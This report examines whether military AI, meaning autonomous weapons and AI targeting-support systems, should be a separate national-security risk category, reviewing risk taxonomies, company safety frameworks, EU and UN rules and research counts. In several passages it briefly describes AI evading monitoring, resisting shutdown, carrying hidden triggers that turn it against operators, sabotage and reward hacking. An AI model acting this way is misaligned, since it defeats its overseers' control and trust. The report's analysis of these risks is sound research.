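# Do Military Autonomy and AI Weapons Need Their Own National-Security Risk Category?

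## What are AI weapons, and what does a risk category do?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces also use artificial intelligence in software that sifts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans of attack. Lists of the national-security risks of AI usually name cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and loss of control over AI itself. They often omit military uses or include them under a broader heading, and whether these uses need their own risk category is an open question. It matters now because armed forces are adopting AI faster than governments are agreeing on rules for it. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, gave their experts another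 two years to work on a text and, as the Turkish outlet A News reported, left open whether it will be legally binding. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how the US military is moving from trials of targeting software to widespread operational use, most recently in Iran.

### Where AI acts in an attack

Armed forces divide the work of attacking a target in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases, which are setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Dividing the work into six steps makes it easier to see where AI is used. Analysts find something, say a group of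 vehicles under trees. They identify the vehicles as a missile battery rather than farm machinery. They select the battery from among other possible targets and match a munition to it. A commander approves the attack, a crew or a machine carries it out, and analysts then assess the damage. In practice, the steps overlap and repeat.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action for a person who formally decides. It can contribute to every step except the strike itself. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask the system for the most important targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed troops nearby. It then returns a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate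 of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The munition now available has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

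In this story, the commander approves the strike, but software has already determined which targets appear on the screen, their order and the numbers attached to them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the central problem is that the system shapes the decision before the human enters it.

Autonomous weapons carry out fewer steps of the sequence, but those steps include the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how they work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Before activation, people give the weapon a "target profile", such as the radar signature, shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. After activation, its sensors measure heat, movement, sound or other signals, and a match with the profile triggers the use of force. The weapon therefore identifies,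 selects and strikes a target without human approval between those steps. The user makes the decision earlier, when activating the weapon, but does not choose, and probably does not know, which object will set it off, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can fit the ICRC's definition without using AI. A landmine that explodes when someone steps on it fits in a rudimentary way, and so do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. A drone that navigates by itself fits only if it also selects its targets and applies force to them. Governments still disagree about which systems should count, but the chair of the UN expert group explained, according to an unofficial UN transcript, that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do.

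Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or plans, is harder to place because the term names a technology, not a stage in the sequence. A large language model can summarise intercepted messages at the start, compare munitions in the middle and draft the damage report at the end. In most of these jobs it is one component of a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help users choose a munition for a given target. In mid-2025 they judged that AI support for setting a campaign's overall goals was still more aspiration than fact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to Anthropic's model Claude, reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command platform. Such a model is a commercial product with millions of civilian uses, so it is odd to call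 it a weapon. The software around it also has uses beyond targeting. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Maven in use at American command headquarters around the world and argues that similar tools can help with almost any decision that draws on large amounts of mixed data.

The same mistake causes harm differently in an autonomous weapon and in a decision-support system. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian car as a military vehicle, it attacks the car unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes that error, it leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the safeguards therefore differ. Safeguards for autonomous weapons mostly limit the types of target, the area and the duration, or provide a way to switch the weapon off. Safeguards for decision support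 depend on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore what they see, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes users less likely to do so.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. The American Patriot air-defence system works this way in manual mode, where it detects and selects an incoming target but an operator has to order the engagement. A weapon has a human on the loop if a person watches and can intervene. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles, can fire without waiting for an order while a supervisor can cancel. This supervision works only if the person has time to intervene, and the ICRC warns that some autonomous weapons may select and engage targets too fast for that. Patriot also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages selected targets independently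 of its operator, so whether the same launcher counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on its setting.

### The duties of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law already applies to all of these systems, whatever new rules states may add. Its three main duties in an attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing the less harmful means and calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

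These judgements depend on circumstances that can change. A civilian lorry requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does that job, and a similar lorry on the same road may be full of fleeing families. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, so the ICRC argues that its user must be satisfied, when activating it, that every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation will be lawful. This standard is hard to meet in a city and much easier to meet for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea. The ICRC observes that armed forces have so far generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and other plainly military objects, mostly in places without civilians. It wants new binding rules partly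 because it sees armed forces moving away from this practice.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out these legal reviews. He also notes that the United States and Israel review weapons even though they are not party to the protocol.

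Buchan argues that software that only gives advice needs a review when it feeds into targeting. Under the definition he adopts, a "means" of warfare is equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability but is not itself a weapon. Israel's Lavender system, which combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, meets this definition even though people make the final decisions. A program that maps terrain does not meet it. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a tool like Lavender could escape review there unless lawyers treated it as an integral part of a weapon.

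Even a willing reviewer faces technical problems. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives its answers, and without an explanation, a good test record may, in Buchan's view, owe more to luck than to judgement. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review whenever a modification alters a weapon's function. That rule suits a missile, which engineers upgrade once every several years. But a commercial language model may have a new version every few months, and it is not obvious which changes should trigger a new review.

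### The four established threats

The threats that usually appear on lists of AI risks make a useful comparison.

AI can strengthen cyberattacks by finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. This can let attackers work faster or with less skill against targets such as hospitals, banks and power grids.

In biology and chemistry, the worry is that a model could give someone without expert training the missing steps towards a pathogen or a toxic agent. Evaluators try to measure this as uplift, which is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than without it.

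Generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce because it can create convincing false text, pictures and voices in large quantities and in almost any language. Governments and other groups can use this disinformation to sway voters, stir up violence or cast doubt on genuine evidence.

Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, for instance by evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. The danger comes from the system's behaviour rather than a user's intentions, so developers look for signs of deception and unauthorised action.

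Military AI already falls under several of these headings. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject names AI in cyber operations, alongside autonomous weapons and decision support, as one of the three military applications that most concern the organization. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list ways decision support might fail, including models that behave well in testing but act against their operators when a hidden trigger appears, and models that pursue a goal slightly different from the one their operators intended. Specialists in loss of control study both problems. The overlap could be an argument against a separate category, if existing headings cover the military cases, or for one, if work on those cases is scattered among teams with other priorities.

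### What a risk category does

A risk category is a named class of harm for which an organisation sets a definition, tests, thresholds and someone responsible. It also needs a budget, or nobody will run the tests. A frontier safety framework is a clear example. It is a published document in which an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. If the category is biological weapons, the definition determines whether the company considers only human diseases or also toxins and crop diseases. A test might compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only a search engine. The threshold is the result, fixed in advance, at which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. The person responsible makes that decision and answers for it. The budget pays for biologists, laboratory time and repeating the tests on the next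 model.

Much depends on which systems such a scheme covers. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not AI decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. Software that ranks targets can therefore fall outside the policy that governs the weapons used against them.

Article 36 can serve as an example of an incomplete category. It has a broad scope and a threshold of sorts, a finding that a weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. But according to the ICRC guide, the article does not specify how a state should reach that finding. It also provides no funding and does not specify who should carry out the review, which could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field. Without a designated reviewer, the duty is easy to neglect, which may be one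 reason so few states were known to perform it.

People who call for a "separate category" can mean any of three things. The most modest is that military AI needs its own heading in a taxonomy, the scheme an organisation uses to sort risks. The case for this depends on whether existing headings miss or misdescribe the harm. Adding a heading takes little effort but changes little by itself. The second claim is that military AI needs its own research programme. Supporting it requires evidence that researchers neglect the subject and that the methods they use for other threats do not transfer to it. The most ambitious claim is that military AI needs its own rules and institutions. Its supporters have to show that existing laws and institutions cannot govern military AI adequately, even with amendments.

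One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more funding for research on the reliability of decision support, but their main proposal for rules is to widen an existing directive. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations demand a new protocol to the CCW that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Their demand doesn't depend on whether any AI company adds a risk category to its framework. Blanchard and Bruun identify three options for how states could handle decision support: bring it into the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. They conclude that the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of the three, and that the choice will have to reflect how much political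 and institutional support each option has.

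## Where do existing risk lists and safety rules put military AI?

Whether military AI needs its own category depends partly on what the existing categories cover. Some documents that guide AI safety work place autonomous weapons in a broad category for weapons and misuse. Others exclude military uses in a scope clause, and many have no entry for them.

### Taxonomies and expert reports

Peter Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository by combining 74 earlier frameworks. It contains 1,725 risks, most of which fit into 24 subdomains, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses the same scheme. The repository lists autonomous weapons under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", together with malware and biological weapons.

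Saeri and colleagues explain the sorting rule in a footnote. A harm belongs in that subdomain if it requires a person to wield AI as a weapon, and under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" if it could arise through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. They admit the two overlap, and Slattery's team put each risk in the single place that seemed most relevant.

This rule works well for a militia that buys attack drones, but less well for an army that lawfully buys targeting software and then shells a bakery because the software misidentified it as a fuel depot. Nobody intended any misuse, and the software had too little capability rather than too much. That error fits better in the repository's subdomains for unreliable systems and for overreliance. The army's haste in buying the software fits under competitive dynamics, which covers races between "state-like actors" as well as between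 companies. The repository therefore covers most of the harms that military AI might cause, but anyone studying them together has to collect them from four or five places. The grouping also makes any ranking based on it less precise. The experts in the 2026 survey who rated the weapons subdomain as one of the most severe were rating malware, pathogens and drones together.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to an official scientific assessment. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the risks into eight sections: AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, reliability, loss of control, labour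 markets, and human autonomy. None is about military use, though several describe problems that a military staff would recognise. The section on reliability covers systems that invent information or give misleading advice, and the section on human autonomy covers automation bias. But the introduction's examples of high-stakes settings are healthcare and critical infrastructure.

The *Singapore Consensus* is a companion to that report and sets out what researchers should work on next. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) prepared the second edition with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, after a meeting in May 2026. Its chapters are organised by method, from assessing risks and building trustworthy systems to controlling those systems and making society more resilient. A note for policymakers groups the same research under headings such as cyber misuse, biological and chemical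 security, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models and loss of control. Armed forces could use much of this research. For instance, work on interrupting an AI agent mid-task applies directly to weapons that a supervisor must be able to stop. But the headings direct funders towards civilian harms and the behaviour of the models themselves.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explicitly excludes military AI. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, with contributors from companies including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Its scope clause acknowledges that military applications are "an important part of AI safety governance" but excludes them "in keeping with its research focus", which restates the decision without explaining it. The report uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier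 AI. Because the assessment covers only non-military settings, a country could do well without any rules for its own armed forces.

### The companies' frameworks

The large AI companies' frontier safety frameworks matter more in practice than any taxonomy, because they tie each category to tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories". The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* have similar lists.

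| Company | Version | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
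| Microsoft | February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |

No company on this list has a category for autonomous weapons, targeting or military planning. Anthropic comes closest with its threshold for automated research, which applies to models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess and partly because that progress could accelerate all the other threats.

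The other place is the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. The policy says this will likely matter first inside AI companies and only "down the line" in government. Claude's reported role in the Maven targeting platform suggests that government use may already deserve attention. However, the threshold covers models that work against their operators, so a model that made an unintended error about a convoy would not meet it.

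OpenAI's criteria for choosing categories help explain such gaps, because a company could apply them in good faith and still leave out military use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A fatal targeting error is plausible and irreversible, but the danger is harder to measure. Testers can count how often a model mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, but the harm also depends on how often an officer accepts the mistake, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Whether the danger is novel is also debatable, since armies struck the wrong targets long before they had language models.

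A company could also deal with military AI outside its risk framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company handles persuasion this way, through rules for how its models behave and limits on using its products for political campaigns. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks on a separate list of research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. The companies likewise restrict military customers through usage policies and contracts. A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model but, unlike a risk category, doesn't commit the company to finding out what the model can do.

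Cybersecurity provides an example of what that commitment involves. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI reached that conclusion from internal tests and expert assessments, and published it the next day. The framework has no critical level for target selection or battle planning, so OpenAI has no comparable threshold for checking a new model's abilities in those areas.

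*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks concentrate on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. Military AI is already a known risk, but the finding suggests that few companies have a routine for adding new categories, so a subject left off the original list is likely to stay off it.

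The lists are also gaining legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, sets fines of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework. A company that makes no commitment on military use cannot be fined for breaking one. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

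### Laws and public bodies

The European rules list much the same risks as the companies do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess by default: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the code gave the industry a common framework for risks that companies had previously assessed unevenly. Most major Western developers had signed it by January 2026, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code is voluntary, but it is the main way developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

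The Act itself, which the EU adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to an image-recognition system sold to both police forces and armies, although it does not govern how the armies use it. The same goes for a large language model on general sale. Its developer has to assess whether it could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, but the Act does not cover a defence ministry's use of the model to rank targets.

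The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in 2024. Its exclusion is broader: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from its work in almost the same words.

Bruun and colleagues describe a "clear separation" within the United Nations between the governance of military and civilian AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in December 2025 the General Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges on other military uses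 of AI.

National institutes for AI safety and security have some links to defence, but their published priorities concern what a hostile user could do with a model. They leave it to defence ministries to judge whether the ministries' own systems are fit for use. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as priorities, and said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The US government gave its Center for AI Standards and Innovation a similar focus that June, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An American taskforce from November 2024 had a broader remit that included "conventional military capabilities" among the areas in which agencies would test advanced models.

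The boundary between civilian and military AI is becoming less clear. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 makes defence one of 11 flagship sectors in which the EU wants to speed up the adoption of AI, including in command and control. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's habit of governing military and civilian AI separately. So far, the EU has combined only its promotion of the two, as the AI Act still regulates only civilian AI.

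### Lists that single it out

Some lists do give military AI its own entry. One is *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the annual report of the Global Challenges Foundation, in which Garcia (2026) presents "AI in military decision-making" as a catastrophic risk. Garcia writes mainly about decision-support systems and stresses the danger of escalation. AI lets an armed force process information and respond faster, which pushes its rivals to speed up too and leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake. Garcia considers AI in nuclear command and early warning the most serious case, because a false alarm there could lead to a nuclear strike. Garcia discusses autonomous weapons mostly in the account of the treaty talks.

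Garcia's entry groups harms that the MIT repository spreads over several subdomains. It also includes unintended war, which a heading built around misuse would probably miss, because two governments can end up in a war neither wants while both use their software as its makers intended. But the entry is only a heading, with no tests or thresholds and no indication of who would have to apply them. Garcia similarly argues that governments lack any shared framework for assessing the risks of military AI.

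The UN also treats military AI as a separate subject. In 2025 the secretary-general published a first report on AI in the military domain, after the General Assembly asked about uses other than autonomous weapons. These examples show that military AI is specific enough to list. They also come from specialists in peace and security. Garcia sits on an international commission on responsible military AI, and the report came out of the UN's disarmament work. Most people who write company frameworks come from other fields, which may explain some of the difference.

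### Why the others leave it out

State sovereignty is the best-documented reason for leaving military AI out. The preamble to the AI Act justifies the military exclusion partly by a clause in the EU's founding treaty that makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Sovereignty explains the European laws well, but it explains little about lists written by companies or academics, who need no government's permission to add a heading. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, but even there the writers had full discretion over the content.

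The preamble adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Other bodies are responsible for the law, but less so for assessing risk. The CCW group deals with autonomous weapons, so a program that only recommends targets falls outside its core subject, and the UN's exchanges on other military uses began as a chance for governments to share views. Governments also seem less prepared for that discussion. In 2025, 31 states sent the secretary-general their views on military AI, compared with 73 submissions to a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons.

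When one body defers to another, a subject can also end up assessed by neither. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and present it as a complement to broader assessments, including the work of the UN's scientific panel. But the panel's mandate excludes military uses. A government official who reads both will find a good deal about AI and employment but no dedicated assessment of AI in targeting.

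A focus on general-purpose models could explain some of the omissions. The *International AI Safety Report* covers models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which excludes a loitering munition whose AI only recognises radar dishes. The same reason could explain the omission of many other autonomous weapons, but not of the many decision-support systems that use language models, which are general-purpose AI by any definition. Nor does it explain the omission by the World Internet Conference, whose definition of frontier AI includes specialised models and robots. A capable autonomous drone could meet that definition, and only the scope clause excludes it.

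For the companies, the most likely reason is that they designed their frameworks with hostile users in mind. Anthropic's first threshold covers people with basic technical training who want to make a chemical or biological weapon. The obvious response is to refuse them, and the company can test whether its refusals hold. A defence ministry, however, is a customer paying for extra ability to use force. If the companies measured danger by uplift, as they usually do, they would be counting their product's success as a hazard.

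This can't be the whole explanation, because the frameworks already go beyond lone attackers. In March 2025 Anthropic (2026) added a threshold for models that could substantially help the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states, although the current policy no longer lists it in that form. Its recommendations for the industry still cover users backed by "top-tier states". Several companies also track misalignment or autonomy, which can cause harm without a hostile user. But the companies have not created a category for cases where a legitimate government uses a model as intended and still causes great harm.

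The expert reports may leave out military AI for a more diplomatic reason. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that rival countries can share much of their safety research "at little to no competitive cost", and their contributors include researchers from American and Chinese companies. That argument is weakest for military AI, because information about how a targeting system fails also shows how to defeat it. Leaving the subject out makes it easier to bring researchers from rival countries together. This is a guess, since none of the three expert reports gives it as a reason, but it would explain why the World Internet Conference called military AI important in one sentence and dropped it in the next.

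## Is military AI studied less than other AI threats?

Military AI can be missing from risk lists and still have a large literature, so its absence doesn't show whether researchers neglect it. Neglect could mean few papers, little research funding, few public tests or benchmarks, or few specialists. Each measure also has to be judged against the size of the risk, since ten papers may be enough for a minor hazard but far too few for one that could start a war. Researchers have counted papers in several ways, but apparently nobody has covered military AI and the four established threats in the same search. There are hardly any published counts of funding, tests or specialists, and most of the evidence on them is indirect.

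### Counting papers

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences to find out whether the field overlooks addiction and the loss of skills. Of 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 (about 12%) were on AI safety, up from about 600 in 2022, but only 10 were on mental and cognitive health. Their search topics include misinformation, cybersecurity and CBRN threats but nothing military, so their data can't show whether the field also overlooks military AI.

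A second count, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), sorts papers by risk. It covers 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics published up to July 2025, each given up to three labels. Cyberattacks were the subject of 40 papers, and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons was the subject of 21. More papers covered problems in the behaviour of AI systems, with 97 on reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but not its intent, and 34 on resistance to shutdown. Even biological weapons, which every major company framework covers, therefore account for a small share of this literature, so a low number for military AI would not prove that researchers neglect it more than they neglect biological weapons.

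Other counts group safety papers by research method. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), research on how models work internally fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. A paper on making image recognition harder to fool would count as robustness research whether the software is used to read hospital scans or guide missiles.

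Searches that start from the military side give very different totals. *Trust or Bust* (2024), a systematic review of trustworthiness in autonomous weapons, began with 10,354 search results. After removing duplicates, papers on other subjects and very short articles, the reviewers kept 45. *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* draws on 621 publications from Scopus, a large index of academic literature. That search and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's cover different kinds of publication, so the 621 and their 21 don't show that autonomous weapons get 30 times the attention of weapons of mass destruction.

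Counting every paper that mentions both AI and the military would greatly overstate how much people study the dangers, because most of this research helps armed forces use machine learning. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) finds that engineering, electronics and computing journals dominate the field, and that American universities and the US Army lead in publications and citations. The field's main themes include psychological disorders, data on soldiers' performance and military medicine.

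### Money, tests and people

There seems to be no published breakdown of funding for AI risk research that separates military AI from other threats. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) reports estimates that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Some of that money pays for testing, but the total doesn't show how much. Research on the risks would have to expand quickly to keep pace with this growth.

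Military AI lags behind other AI threats most clearly in public testing. The large AI companies test new models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, as their frameworks require, but those frameworks require no tests of targeting. Academics can build on the methods the companies publish. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review by MINT, a research group that works on the ethics of AI, includes one cyber evaluation. Its developers analysed more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks and designed 50 challenges to find the stages of an attack at which a model would save the attacker the most effort. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded at 16% of the challenges. That score is long out of date, but other researchers can repeat the test on newer models. The nearest equivalents for military decisions are wargame experiments with language models.

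Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why some harms are studied more than others, and two of them fit military AI well. Researchers favour harms that are easy to identify and problems on which they can expect to make progress. A tester can read a model's answer and see whether it contains instructions for making a nerve agent. Testing whether an analyst trusts a list of targets too much requires the analyst, a realistic workload and a record of which targets were real, and few universities have any of these.

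The number of specialists is as hard to measure as the amount of funding. The survey by Saeri and colleagues provides a rough estimate, since its 272 experts stated which risks they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in the category that covers weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 96 in disinformation and surveillance, 125 in AI systems that pursue their own goals and 163 in lack of transparency. But the 84 include people who work on malware or pathogens, so the number who know about autonomous weapons could be much smaller.

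*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the effects of AI on combat, military decisions and the norms of warfare "understudied" and describes AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions about governing military AI. Defence officials led the first efforts at regulation, with little input from scientists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to take part at every stage of regulation, so they have a stake in saying the subject is neglected. But they also list 26 military systems, more than half of them deployed by 2024, so it is hard to argue that the subject is too speculative to study.

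### The claim of neglect

The claim that military AI is neglected is several years old. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, describes the risks of AI-enabled warfare as "under-studied and under-funded" in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. Ruhl (2022) made the same case in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

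Founders Pledge gives three reasons for the neglect:

1. The largest organisations in the field concentrate on humanitarian problems, which leaves strategic dangers such as accidental escalation and nuclear instability with less attention.
2. The few people who do study strategic dangers receive even less funding, and there is a shortage of talent.
3. The solution with the most advocates, a treaty banning "killer robots", is not the most achievable one.

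The first reason still partly holds. The treaty talks in Geneva deal mainly with humanitarian law. In May 2025, 96 states met in New York for separate consultations on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that many of them welcomed the chance to discuss other matters, such as police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups.

The second reason was a judgement about the field in 2022, and part of it is now out of date. The UN Security Council held formal meetings on AI and international security in 2023, 2024 and 2025. An independent commission on military AI, which grew out of a series of intergovernmental summits, published its recommendations in September 2025. These events don't show how many researchers work on escalation or who pays them, but more than a handful of specialists now raise the subject of strategic risk.

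The third reason is more about people favouring the wrong solution than about neglect, since this can happen even when many people work on a problem. Founders Pledge wanted donors to support research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make conflict through misunderstanding less likely. Its advice could be right even if autonomous weapons already had more researchers than any other AI risk.

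In April 2024 Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament then at Stanford University, made a different complaint in the *Financial Times*. *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced AI safety institutes, none of which governed military uses of AI. President Biden's executive order on AI also exempted national security systems from much of its implementation. Schaake found this odd at a time when journalists were reporting that Israel had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as potential targets, an account that the Israeli military disputes in part. At the AI summit in Seoul the next month, governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes, and Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, called the omission of military applications the "elephant in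 the room".

Schaake argued mainly for including binding limits on military AI in the safety debate, and such limits depend more on political will than on research. But mandates also affect research, because an institute with no responsibility for military systems has little reason to hire people who understand them. The American taskforce set up that November partly addressed this problem, since its remit included conventional military capabilities.

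The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, agrees that the AI safety debate is silent on military systems but proposes a different remedy. It wants armed forces to use traditional safety engineering, in which a developer states exactly what a system is for and then has to prove that it is safe enough for that use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing these methods with vaguer ones, and argues that talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks has made it easier to adopt military AI with lower safety standards. If this is right, more AI safety papers about the military would be a poor sign of progress. The number of engineers who test such systems against a stated use would be a better measure, but nobody publishes it.

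### The literature on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons themselves are a weak example of neglect. Philosophers have argued for well over a decade about who is responsible when a weapon adapts to its surroundings and kills civilians in a way that neither its designer nor its operator could have foreseen. It seems unfair to hold either fully responsible, yet somebody ought to answer for the deaths. The MINT review traces this problem to a 2012 paper by Hellström, who predicted that people would increasingly blame the weapon, because institutions need something to blame and a machine is convenient. Other writers argue that a machine that kills a person on the basis of sensor readings violates that person's dignity by treating them as an object, which would be wrong even if the machine never hit a civilian. Lawyers and diplomats have spent years on human control, including how much the law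 requires and at what stage of an attack.

Permanent institutions support this work. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) first covered the regulation of autonomous weapons in its 2014 yearbook and has covered it every year since 2017. It has also published studies on humanitarian law, nuclear risk and the design of a possible treaty. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has worked on autonomy in weapons for about as long. The ICRC publishes legal analysis and suggests wording to the negotiators in Geneva. Few other AI risks had this much institutional support a decade ago.

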